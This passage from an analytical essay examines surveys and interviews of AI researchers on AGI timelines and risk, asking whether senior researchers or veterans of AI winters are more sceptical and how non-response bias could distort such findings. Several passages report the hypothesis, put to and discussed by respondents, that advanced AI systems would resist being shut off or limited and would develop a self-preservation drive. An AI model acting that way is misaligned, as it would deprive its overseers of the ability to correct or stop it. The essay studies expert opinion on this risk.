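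The interviews also showed that some researchers who said AGI would never happen were less settled on that answer than a survey would suggest. Thirty people said at some point in their interview that AGI wouldn't happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of these nine cases, and in each the person had said "never" first. A questionnaire would have recorded only one answer from each person, probably the first. The most common reason people gave for thinking humanity would never develop AGI was that they couldn't see current progress in AI leading to it.

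Gates's first argument about danger, the alignment problem, was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point and 40 never did. Since 58 called it invalid at some point, at least 18 must have called it both valid and invalid. The second argument, which Gates called "instrumental incentives", was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited. Again 55 people called it valid at some point, while 36 never did.

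People who rejected the alignment argument often thought that developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work or catch it by testing systems before release. Others thought perfect alignment was unnecessary, or pointed out that humans have alignment problems too. The most common replies to the argument about instrumental incentives were that designers wouldn't give a system an objective that caused the problem, and that humans or other AI systems would supervise the system.

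Some answers were closer to doubting that the risk should be a priority. Seventeen people were more worried about misuse of AI, and 11 considered other large-scale risks more dangerous. Of the 55 who gave an answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested. Those who weren't interested tended to have other research priorities or skills, or wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems. This share probably overstates interest among researchers generally, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never happen.

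Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) had taken some new action at work because of it. The question didn't cover whether they had become more or less worried. Since about half reported a lasting effect from an hour's conversation, many of these researchers probably hadn't formed firm opinions beforehand.

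### Did senior interviewees answer differently?

Gates's interviewees had a median age of about 30, estimated from the dates of their first degrees. They included 38 PhD students, ten assistant professors, two associate professors and only three full professors. Among the 81 whose PhD dates were available, the longest-serving had started in about 1993, as the second AI winter was ending. The study therefore included almost nobody who had done AI research during an AI winter.

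Gates (2022), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, spent more than 40 hours looking for characteristics that would predict how a researcher would respond to these conversations. One was the h-index, a measure of citations. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

| Measure of seniority | People with data | Whether or when AGI will arrive | Validity of both risk arguments | Interest in alignment work |
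|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95 | No clear pattern | Those who rejected them were perhaps a couple of years younger | No clear pattern |
| h-index | 86, excluding one outlier | People with shorter timelines tended to score higher | People who accepted them scored higher on average | No difference |
| Years since starting PhD | 81 | People with more years were more likely to think AGI would happen | No significant correlation | No significant correlation |
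| Professional rank | 97 | No significant correlation | No significant correlation | No significant correlation |

People who had started their PhDs longer ago were somewhat more likely to think that AGI will happen, which is the opposite of what one would expect if long experience made people sceptical. The correlation was 0.24 among 78 people, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.44, so the relationship could be moderate or almost nonexistent.

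The correlation with PhD dates could also be a fluke. The analysis compared characteristics such as rank, country and specialism with a dozen responses, producing at least 366 correlations. If none of them were real, about 18 should still have passed the usual 5% test by chance. 17 did in one version of the analysis, and 26 did in another that classified people's specialisms differently. The correlation with PhD dates appears in both versions, but only because specialism doesn't affect it. The five recommended researchers may also have contributed to it, since they were generally senior and Gates had chosen them for their opinions on safety.

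Gates puts more weight on citations, and lists greater sympathy for the risk arguments "among top researchers" as one of the main findings. The average h-index was higher among people who accepted both arguments. But a few very highly cited people can raise an average a lot, and when the analysis used people's h-index rank instead, the correlation with sympathy wasn't significant. The evidence is stronger for researchers at highly ranked universities, who were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). University rank doesn't measure seniority, though, because even a first-year student at a famous university counts as highly ranked.

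No measure of seniority significantly predicted whether the interview had a lasting effect either. This is only weak evidence against the idea that senior researchers are more set in their views, because few interviewees were very senior.

Gates also looked at someone else's analysis of the 2022 conference-author survey but did not check it independently. In that analysis, people early in their careers seemed more concerned about AI risk on all three questions compared, though the size of the difference varied. This fits the 2023 survey, in which people with long experience were slightly less worried. The two surveys sampled similar people and shared many questions, so together they make a small difference more believable, but neither shows what causes it.

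### Could unfamiliarity with safety research explain a gap?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested whether researchers who doubt the danger of AI know less about the arguments for it. He surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

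Field found that opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

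The people who favoured the "tool" view were less familiar with safety research. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People more familiar with this term were less inclined to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than humans. 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

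A correlation of −0.23 is small, with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared). Much of the correlation could come from a few safety researchers, who are naturally both familiar with the field and worried. Only seven of them seem to have answered these questions, since their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, they scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, those seven people among the 87 or so who finished the survey would by themselves produce a correlation of about −0.16.

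It isn't clear that familiarity causes concern, either. People who were already worried may have looked into the subject more, which could also explain the link between prior thought and concern in the 2023 survey. Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and found only minor changes of opinion afterwards.

Even if familiarity with AI safety does cause concern, it probably can't explain why senior researchers would be less worried. They would have to know less about safety than junior researchers, but Gates found that people of higher rank were more likely to have heard of AI alignment, with a correlation of 0.27. If rank affected concern only through familiarity, multiplying this by the correlation between familiarity and concern would give 0.06, so senior people would be very slightly more worried. A survey would need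 roughly 2,000 respondents to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

This might not apply to older researchers outside these samples. A retired professor who no longer attends conferences could easily know less about alignment than a doctoral student. Field's survey doesn't test this, because it doesn't compare experience with opinions. It reports years of experience only by type of job, with a median of about five years for academics.

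### Kruel's written interviews

Alexander Kruel reached some of the older researchers missing from Gates's sample. Starting in 2011, he emailed questions to experts and published their answers on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. In his invitation, which *Interview Series On Risks From AI* reproduces, he called each recipient "a noted expert" and said the questions were about AGI and its possible risks. He wrote to people who were famous or highly cited, people he found through Wikipedia and search engines, and people others suggested. He said he had no well-defined method of selection.

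AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* covers interviews with 37 people. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. Among the 20 people who answered in full, the median dates were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. The 50% date is 15 years earlier than the one given by the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, but AI Impacts classes ten of the 27 people with the most detailed predictions as AGI researchers.

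The medians also leave out people who wouldn't give precise dates, some of whom were the most sceptical. In one set of interviews, five of the eight people who answered the question on timing gave dates for a 50% chance, with a median of 2030. John Tromp wouldn't make projections more than 40 years ahead, and expected computers to master only specialised tasks in that time. Michael Dyer thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI before mid-century was at least 50 years too early. Peter Gacs thought jokes about the stupidity of machines wouldn't become outdated for at least 80 years. Counting these three as later than 2050 would move the group's median to at least 2041.

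Long experience didn't lead everyone to the same view of the danger. Kruel asked how likely human extinction would be if someone built a self-modifying AGI that wasn't provably safe. Pat Hayes, who had worked in AI since the 1960s, answered, "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Dyer, who had published a book on language understanding in 1983, thought humans were certain to lose their dominance and would escape extinction only "if our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". Both had worked through the second AI winter. Like Stuart Russell, Dyer took the danger seriously even though he didn't expect human-level AI soon.

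AI Impacts concludes that most respondents seemed to find extinction implausible. But it calls its published selection of answers arbitrary and doesn't compare older interviewees with younger ones.

### Past promises as a reason for doubt

Gacs is one of the few people in these studies who can be identified as giving past hype as a reason. He told Kruel that he was "very cautious with numbers" because the promise of AI was already 50 years old. He was a professor, but he worked mainly on theoretical computer science, so he may have watched AI's disappointments from outside the field.

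A more recent study suggests that such doubts are part of academic culture. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, report on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. They asked whether AI systems would take over AI research, and whether this would cause an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI builds a better one at an accelerating pace. They invited 182 people, some of whom they found by asking early interviewees to recommend people who might disagree with the interviewees' own views. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

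Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Field and colleagues attribute this partly to a sceptical academic environment "shaped by decades of unfulfilled AI promises", and partly to peer review, which rewards criticism. One professor described the attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A doctoral student worried that academics who raised the subject could seem like crackpots.

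One former employee of an AI company recalled that colleagues there remembered objections from two and four years earlier, which "just turned out to be false". Company researchers could therefore be learning from the sceptics' failed predictions, and academics from the optimists'. Some participants also noted that strong believers in AI often leave universities for the companies, and others that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate.

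The academics ranged from PhD students to professors, so the difference between academia and industry isn't a difference in seniority. Of the nine, five were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral fellow and three were professors. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one PhD student doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field. These are only two people, but their views are the opposite of what we would expect if senior researchers were more cautious about what AI can do.

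In 16 transcripts, Field and colleagues found scepticism about explosive growth for technical reasons, most often limited computing power. They don't count how many people mentioned past promises. They also cite two smaller interview studies, with eight and five researchers, which focused on technical bottlenecks and forecasts.

The main published findings from Gates's interviews don't include a count either. The closest figure comes from a question about how interviewees would change their colleagues' views of AI; 13 of the 41 who responded thought AI was overhyped. That complaint was about hype in 2022, and a young researcher who had never heard of the AI winters could have made it. One interviewee appealed to history in another way, saying that the problems and algorithms people call AI had "changed dramatically over the past 50 years".

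Field's earlier survey provides an indirect clue. To write its questions, he used a language model to extract the main objections to AI risk from 42 of Gates's transcripts, then turned the top nine into statements. None of the nine mentions failed predictions or AI winters. One is that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". 42% of respondents agreed, and some of them may have had past failures in mind. One respondent dismissed a passage predicting rapid progress by comparing it to Kurzweil's books, which extrapolate from the growth of computing power. Field doesn't give that person's age or experience.

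Searching the 83 anonymised transcripts that Gates's interviewees agreed to share could give a better count of references to AI winters, hype and failed forecasts. Splitting the count by rank would show whether senior people raise these subjects more often. But even a clear difference wouldn't show that the winters had made senior people more sceptical overall, because a doctoral student can learn about the failed forecasts from a supervisor and become just as doubtful as someone who lived through them.

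## Could non-response and sampling hide or create a seniority gap?

Most of the people invited to the main surveys of AI researchers didn't respond. If the senior people who didn't respond think differently from those who did, a survey could miss a real gap between senior and junior researchers or show one that doesn't exist.

| Survey or interview study | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
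| AAAI fellows, 2016 | 193 | 80 | 41% |
| Most cited AI authors (TOP100), 2013 | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| Conference authors, 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| Conference authors, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Conference authors, 2022 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| Field's survey, 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Gates's interviews, 2022 | Not known | 97 | Usually under 5% |
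| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2026 | About 100,000 | About 4,250 | 4% |

The AAAI fellows were the most willing to reply, probably because their own association sent the survey and it had only one question. The conference-author surveys came from strangers and took 12 minutes in 2016 and about 16 in 2023. AI Impacts also has results from 2024 (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*) and mentions "tens of thousands" of non-respondents. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was at most about 7%.

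People disagree about whether 15% is low. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but surveys sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. A commenter called lilly, replying to Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, countered that leading medical journals ask for more than 60%. Neither comparison shows how far off the results are. For a percentage, the error from non-response is

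error = share who didn't reply × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

If respondents and non-respondents differ by ten percentage points, a survey's estimate is off by 5.9 points at the AAAI fellows' response rate, 8.5 points at the 2023 rate and 9.6 points at a rate of 4%. The difference in opinion therefore matters more than the exact response rate. A very low rate is still a bad sign, because the few people who respond may be unusual.

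### Senior researchers reply less often

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents and a random sample of 399 authors who hadn't responded. (They don't explain why 406 is more than the 352 replies they report.) It had been 8.6 years on average since respondents started their PhDs, compared with 11.1 years for non-respondents. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap this large only about six times in 100,000. Respondents also had fewer citations on average (2,741 against 4,528).

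The 2016 paper calls these differences small. That is fair for career length, where the 2.5-year gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. That gap would add about a year to a 40-year forecast, based on the paper's estimate of how timelines vary with seniority. It is less fair for citations, since the non-respondents had 65% more.

The pattern was similar in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as invited authors in general, which implies a response rate of about 10% instead of 15%. But 1,000 citations is well below the average among the 2016 respondents. The team also collected PhD dates for 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents but doesn't report how response rates varied by PhD date. People with very long careers could have been much less than 69% as likely to reply.

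Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she ignored her invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the people who do answer get less email or are keen to make themselves heard, and so tend to be junior.

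### Reweighting for the missing seniors

The usual remedy is weighting, which counts each reply from an under-represented group more heavily. If authors with at least 1,000 citations were 20% of those invited in 2023, then at 69% of the usual response rate they would be only 13.8% of respondents.

Among these authors, 59.0% gave an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. The share among everyone else must then have been

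(57.8% − 0.138 × 59.0%) / 0.862 = 57.6%

Restoring the highly cited authors to 20% of the total gives

0.2 × 59.0% + 0.8 × 57.6% = 57.9%

The headline figure changes by 0.1 percentage points, because highly cited respondents gave nearly the same answers as the others. Assuming that highly cited people were 40% of those invited would change it by 0.2 points.

Weighting for a lower response rate would make little difference even for the least worried group in the survey, people with at least 20 years in their field. Among them, the share was 48.0%. If they were 10% of those invited and also 69% as likely to respond, weighting would lower the headline figure from 57.8% to 57.5%. Joshua Blake, who also commented on Grace's post, wanted the team to try a correction of this kind but expected only small effects.

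### What weighting can't repair

Weighting assumes that the senior people who replied have the same opinions as those who didn't. In the first example, about 90% of the highly cited authors didn't reply. Suppose that only 30% of these silent authors would have given an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance. The true share among all highly cited authors would be

0.104 × 59% + 0.896 × 30% = 33%

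If the less cited respondents were representative of their group, the real gap between the two groups would be almost 25 percentage points. The survey would still show highly cited authors as slightly more worried than others, and weighting would still give 57.9%, because giving unrepresentative respondents more weight doesn't make them representative.

Non-response can also create a gap. If people who hold an opinion are *k* times as likely to reply as people who don't, then

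odds among respondents = *k* × odds among everyone invited

where the odds are the share who hold the opinion divided by the share who don't. Suppose that 58% of newcomers and 58% of veterans see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the odds in both groups are 0.58 / 0.42, or 1.38. Newcomers reply whatever they think, but worried veterans are only two-thirds as likely to reply as unworried ones. The odds among the veterans who reply fall to 0.92, which is a share of 48%. The survey would then show a ten-point gap, about the same as the one between all respondents and those with 20 years in their field in 2023, even though newcomers and veterans actually agree.

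If *k* were the same in both groups, their shares would both be wrong but would still match. A tendency for worried people to reply more often therefore distorts a comparison by seniority only if it is stronger at one career stage than another. That is plausible, because a doctoral student might spend 16 minutes on a survey for the $50 reward, whatever the topic, while a busy professor might reply only if they care about the subject.

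### How far the silent fellows could move the AAAI result

Nobody has published the ages or citations of the AAAI fellows who didn't reply to Etzioni, so the replies can't be weighted to correct for non-response. Of the 80 fellows who replied, 20 (25%) said that superintelligence would never arrive. Among all 193 fellows, the share could be anywhere from 10% (20 / 193), if none of the 113 who didn't reply would have said "never", to 69% (133 / 193), if all of them would have.

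This range is far wider than the confidence interval of 18% to 32%. It spans 59 percentage points because 59% of fellows didn't reply. The same calculation for the 2023 survey gives an almost uninformative range of about 8% to 94% for the share who saw at least a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

The extremes are unrealistic, because the 113 experts who didn't reply would hardly all agree on a question that divided the 80 who did. It is more believable that fellows who thought "never" were between half and twice as likely to reply as the rest, which would put the true share between 14% and 40%. At 14%, the fellows would look much less sceptical than the published 25% suggests. At 40%, they would be about as sceptical as the voters at AI@50.

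Etzioni's main finding is more robust. Six of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. Even if fellows with this view were only half as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be 14%. For this to be the majority view, 91 of the 113 fellows who didn't reply would have to hold it.

Non-response can distort a median more than a percentage. In Müller and Bostrom's TOP100 group, 71 of the 100 people didn't reply, and their answers could have put the whole group's median at any date.

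### The dispute over interest bias

Critics of the conference-author surveys suspect that people who already worry about AI are more willing to take part. Tom Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, told Scientific American that he read the questions for the 2023 survey and declined to answer. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to being told to assume that HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because he thought speculation about extinction distracted from more urgent problems. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity.

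AI Impacts has several replies, and some are better than others.

**The invitation was vague.** It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, which should limit response bias among people who have never heard of the survey. But the emails named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, and Dietterich began his complaint with "As in previous years". People who have published for a long time are probably more likely to recognise the survey, so the vague wording may do least to prevent bias among senior researchers.

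AI Impacts also reports that in 2022 it tried different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk. Every combination got a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. AI Impacts says this wasn't a careful experiment. It also measured only how many people replied, and that number wouldn't change if a logo attracted some worried people and put off as many doubters.

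**Respondents received payment.** In a pilot for the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to about 1,000 people and nothing to another 1,000. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment gives people who aren't interested in the subject a reason to answer, which should reduce interest bias. But the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano commented under Grace's post that it could also attract more academics and junior employees. People in industry were in fact only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But payment can matter to senior people too. Gates doubted that the five recommended researchers, who were generally more senior than the other interviewees, would have agreed to talk without payment.

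The commenter lilly suggested inviting fewer people and paying each of them $100. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, it lowered the response rate. She gave no figures, and AI Impacts still lists paying some people much more than $50 as a way it could measure the bias. Comparing the pilot's paid and unpaid respondents might have provided another test. People who answer without pay are presumably more interested in the topic, so if they were also more worried, that would suggest interest bias. The published paper doesn't make this comparison.

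**Almost everyone who started the 2023 survey (95%) finished it.** On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. This leaves little room for bias from worried people staying while others dropped out. That bias could be larger in the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. The 2023 completion rate also doesn't measure bias from the roughly 15,200 people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts argues that if many people had avoided the survey because they expected questions about extinction, more people would have quit on reaching those questions. But someone partway through a survey who expects $50 at the end has a good reason to continue, even if they dislike the questions.

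Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see the first three pages, the third of which mentioned human extinction. If all of them left because they thought the risk was negligible, including them would lower the share who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 5% chance from 57.8% to about 49%. Many probably left for unrelated reasons, so the real effect should be smaller.

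**Few respondents had a special interest in the subject.** Only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and 10.3% had thought that much about its social impacts. Grace and colleagues conclude that people with an ideological interest in the future of AI can't have been a large proportion of the respondents. This is a good argument that campaigners didn't dominate the sample, but milder interest could still have influenced who replied. In 2016, for example, another 31% had thought "a lot" about timing. The 2023 survey's question about social impacts illustrated "a lot" with "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". Without the same information about non-respondents, we can't tell whether such people were over-represented. The figures also don't show how many doubters stayed away.

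Respondents who had thought little about the subject still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, so campaigners can't explain the headline result. But this doesn't address non-response by a senior researcher like Dietterich, who had thought about the subject and declined to take part because of it.

**The funders had little influence.** AI Impacts says that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on payments to reduce bias while trying to create it. This convincingly answers the charge that it deliberately attracted worried people. Funding could still affect which questions an organisation thinks worth asking, but junior and senior respondents would have received the same ones. The funders would affect the comparison between the two groups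 mainly if knowing about them put off more people at one career stage than another.

Christiano tried to estimate how large the bias could be. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. He calculated that the true figure would be only about 20% if worried people were three times as likely to reply, but he thought such a strong effect was implausible for a survey about "progress in AI". He noted that the largest demographic differences in response rates, such as those between junior and senior authors, were around 1.5 times, and thought the effect of opinions might be similar. The true share could then be 30% or 50%, depending on the direction of the bias.

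This is a reasonable guess, though nobody has measured how much opinions affect the response rate. An effect of 1.5 times would matter little for the headline figures, because a large minority of researchers would be worried either way. It is a bigger problem for comparisons by seniority. In the example above, newcomers and veterans agree but appear to differ by ten points, and an effect of exactly 1.5 times among veterans alone would produce that gap.

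There is little direct evidence about why people decline. In 2024, AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their reasons, and 12 did, far too few to separate by career stage. Two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

### People who never receive an invitation

A survey's sampling frame, the list of people who could receive an invitation, can also skew its results. A list of recent conference authors leaves out retired professors, managers who no longer write papers, and company researchers whose employers keep their work secret. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also couldn't reach about 15% of the 21,800 authors on their list, because they found no email address or the message failed.

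A list drawn from published papers contains many junior people for each senior one. If a professor publishes five papers in a year, each with a different student, the list gains five students and one professor. This doesn't bias the comparison between junior and senior researchers, but it leaves fewer seniors to compare.

The senior researchers on the list are those with the most active research groups. Suppose each paper has an independent one-in-four chance of acceptance, and one acceptance puts its author on the list. A professor who submits ten papers then has a 94% chance of appearing (1 − 0.75¹⁰), while a professor who submits one has a 25% chance. Someone running a large, successful group may well be more optimistic about the field than a colleague of the same age who publishes occasionally.

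*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are hopeful about the field's potential, and Blake made a similar point about anyone who chooses AI as a career. This selection could grow stronger with time. If a group of new researchers were half optimists and half doubters, and 20% of the optimists and 40% of the doubters left each decade, 64% of those remaining after 20 years would be optimists, even if nobody had changed their mind. If experience also made people more sceptical, the two effects could cancel out, and a survey would find no difference between veterans and newcomers.

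The choice of venues also matters. Mitchell complained to Scientific American that the 2023 survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, FAccT and AIES. People who publish there may be more likely to see extinction as a distraction from present harms, but there is no evidence on whether leaving them out would affect the results more for senior or junior researchers.

In 2016, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their respondents represented machine learning and not AI as a whole. They were reassured by Walsh's survey, whose dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were close to the machine learning authors' median of 2057. They describe his question as almost identical to theirs, but it defined HLMI less demandingly. His experts would presumably have given later dates under the stricter definition, so the gap between machine learning and the wider field may have been larger than it looked. If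 the wider field also has more long-serving researchers, a survey of machine learning authors alone would miss some of the sceptical senior researchers. The 2023 survey is more reassuring, since adding broader AI venues made almost no difference to its HLMI forecast.

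## Are researchers who worked through an AI winter more sceptical?

No study has properly tested whether researchers who worked through an AI winter are more sceptical than their colleagues. The large surveys include few of these people, and the polls of eminent researchers didn't separate them from other respondents. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a poll from just before the first winter and a small study that surveyed the same people twice.

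### How many winter veterans are in the surveys?

The average respondent to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey of conference authors had been in the field for 8.6 years, compared with 29 years for someone who began a PhD in 1987, as the second AI winter set in. Grace and colleagues don't report how many respondents had started by 1993, when that winter ended, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

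Suppose that the number of respondents falls by a constant proportion with each extra year of service. With an average of 8.6 years, this pattern gives a median of 6 years, which matches the median career length in the survey. The share of respondents with at least 23 years would then be

e^(−23/8.6) = 7%

or about 14 of the 200 people in the comparison by seniority. Only about three of them would have started by 1980, early enough to have trained during the first winter.

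Fourteen people are too few to show anything but a very large difference. Judging by how much individual forecasts varied, the winter veterans would have had to forecast timelines about two and a half times as long as everyone else's for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

The 2023 survey's most senior groups are people who began a PhD by 2003 and people with at least 20 years in their current field. Both include researchers who started too late to have worked through an AI winter. The median respondent had five years in their area. If the number of respondents kept halving with every further five years, only a quarter of those with at least 20 years would have at least 30, and so have entered by 1993. The slightly lower risk estimates of people with at least 20 years in their field could therefore come mostly from researchers who never worked through a winter.

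Haigh's account suggests a looser definition, in which the second winter lasted about two decades. If so, everyone who had started in AI by 2003 worked through part of it, and the 2023 survey would cover the winter-era cohort reasonably well. The survey would then be mild evidence against working through a winter having a large effect on views of AI's danger, since people with PhDs from that period gave almost the same answers as respondents in general.

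The AAAI fellows Etzioni polled in 2016 probably included far more people who had worked through an AI winter than the respondents to either survey did, but he didn't break down their answers by age. The quarter who answered "never" could have been mostly people who were working in the field in the 1970s or mostly people who started in 1995.

### Age, period and cohort effects

Even a survey with hundreds of winter veterans would have trouble isolating the effect of a winter. Researchers' opinions could differ because of how long they have worked (an age effect), when someone asks them (a period effect) or when they entered the field (a cohort effect). These are hard to separate because

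entry year = survey year − years of service

Any comparison that holds one of the three constant changes both of the others:

| Comparison | Constant | Different |
|---|---|---|
| People who entered in 1987 and 2007, both asked in 2016 | Survey year | Service (29 and 9 years) and entry year |
| One person who entered in 1987, asked in 2016 and again in 2026 | Entry year | Service (29 and 39 years) and survey year |
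| People with 29 years of service, one asked in 2016 and one in 2026 | Service | Entry year (1987 and 1997) and survey year |

A single survey allows only the comparison in the top row. If the researcher who entered the field in 1987 is more sceptical, the reason could be the winter or the 20 extra years of work. *Forecasting AI Progress*, for example, uses years since an undergraduate degree as a proxy for age, but that number could equally indicate the era in which someone trained.

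Repeating the survey doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose that each year of experience adds one year to a researcher's forecast, and that nothing else matters. In 2016, the 1987 entrant's forecast would be 20 years longer than the 2007 entrant's, and both forecasts would be ten years longer by 2026. Suppose instead that experience has no effect, but each later entry year makes forecasts one year shorter and each passing calendar year makes everyone's forecast one year longer. The forecasts would be exactly the same, so no amount of data on forecasts, service and dates would be enough to distinguish the two explanations.

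The problem applies only to steady trends, though, and a winter is a particular event. If living through the second winter matters, opinion should jump between people who started shortly before 1993 and those who started shortly after. The jump would appear at about 23 years in the field in a 2016 survey and at about 33 in a 2026 survey, whereas an effect of growing older would appear at the same number of years in both. In practice the jump would be blurred, because someone who started in 1992 saw only the end of the winter, and because funding and interest returned gradually.

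### Training and people who left

Veterans also differ from newcomers in their training, as many of them learned symbolic AI. Like regional differences, this could make it appear that the winters made veterans more sceptical when they didn't. Suppose that symbolic researchers expect AGI in 60 years and neural-network researchers expect it in 40, whatever their age. If 80% of veterans and 10% of newcomers come from the symbolic tradition, veterans will on average expect AGI 14 years later than newcomers, even if the winters had no effect on their views.

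One remedy is to compare people within the same specialism, and it is safer to match them on the specialism they trained in than on the one they work in now. The collapse of expert systems may have persuaded some people to leave symbolic AI for machine learning. Comparing them only with other machine learning researchers would ignore that change, which can be part of the effect researchers are looking for.

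Surveys of current researchers also miss people who left AI during a winter, who may have been the most disillusioned. But optimists also lost their jobs when expert-systems companies went bankrupt, and some of them may still expect AGI.

### What researchers expected before the first winter

A common story is that the AI winters made wildly optimistic researchers cautious. If so, researchers should have been optimistic in 1972, a year before the Lighthill Report. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. He says very little about how the poll worked, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it isn't clear whether he ran it himself.

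The respondents estimated how long it would take to build a computer system with intelligence at an adult human level:

| Years | Answers | Share of 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 17 | 27% |
| 50 | 19 | 31% |
| More than 50 | 25 | 40% |

Müller and Bostrom present the numbers in the middle column as percentages, but they add up to only 62. They are probably numbers of people, in which case five of the 67 didn't answer.

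The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that almost all later surveys produced shorter medians, of 30 to 40 years. She notes that the poll seems to have offered only five options, so people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, 71% of those who answered chose 50 years or more. Most respondents therefore already thought human-level AI could be a long way off before they had been through an AI winter.

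Some of the pioneers had been much more hopeful a decade earlier. John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", according to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was writing 25 years later and is cited by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By April 1972, McCarthy thought that nobody knew how long it would take, because some fundamental discoveries had yet to be made.

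Disappointing results may have changed researchers' minds before funding fell. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for machine translation while arguing that AI was here to stay. If projects that failed in the 1960s had already made researchers cautious, the winter didn't necessarily cause scepticism among people who trained in the 1970s.

There is some evidence that opinion became more sceptical between 1972 and 2006. In the 1972 poll, 29% of those who answered expected human-level AI within 20 years. At the AI@50 conference in 2006, after both winters, only 7% of voters expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within 25 years. But the 2006 question described a more demanding achievement, and the voters included students who had never experienced a winter. The difference could also be a period effect that influenced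 everyone in the field, whether or not they had worked through a winter. In 2012 and 2013, half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents saw an even chance of HLMI by 2040, so any earlier pessimism had either faded or was not shared by the people they surveyed.

The 1972 poll also included a question about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. So researchers were already divided about the danger before the first winter began.

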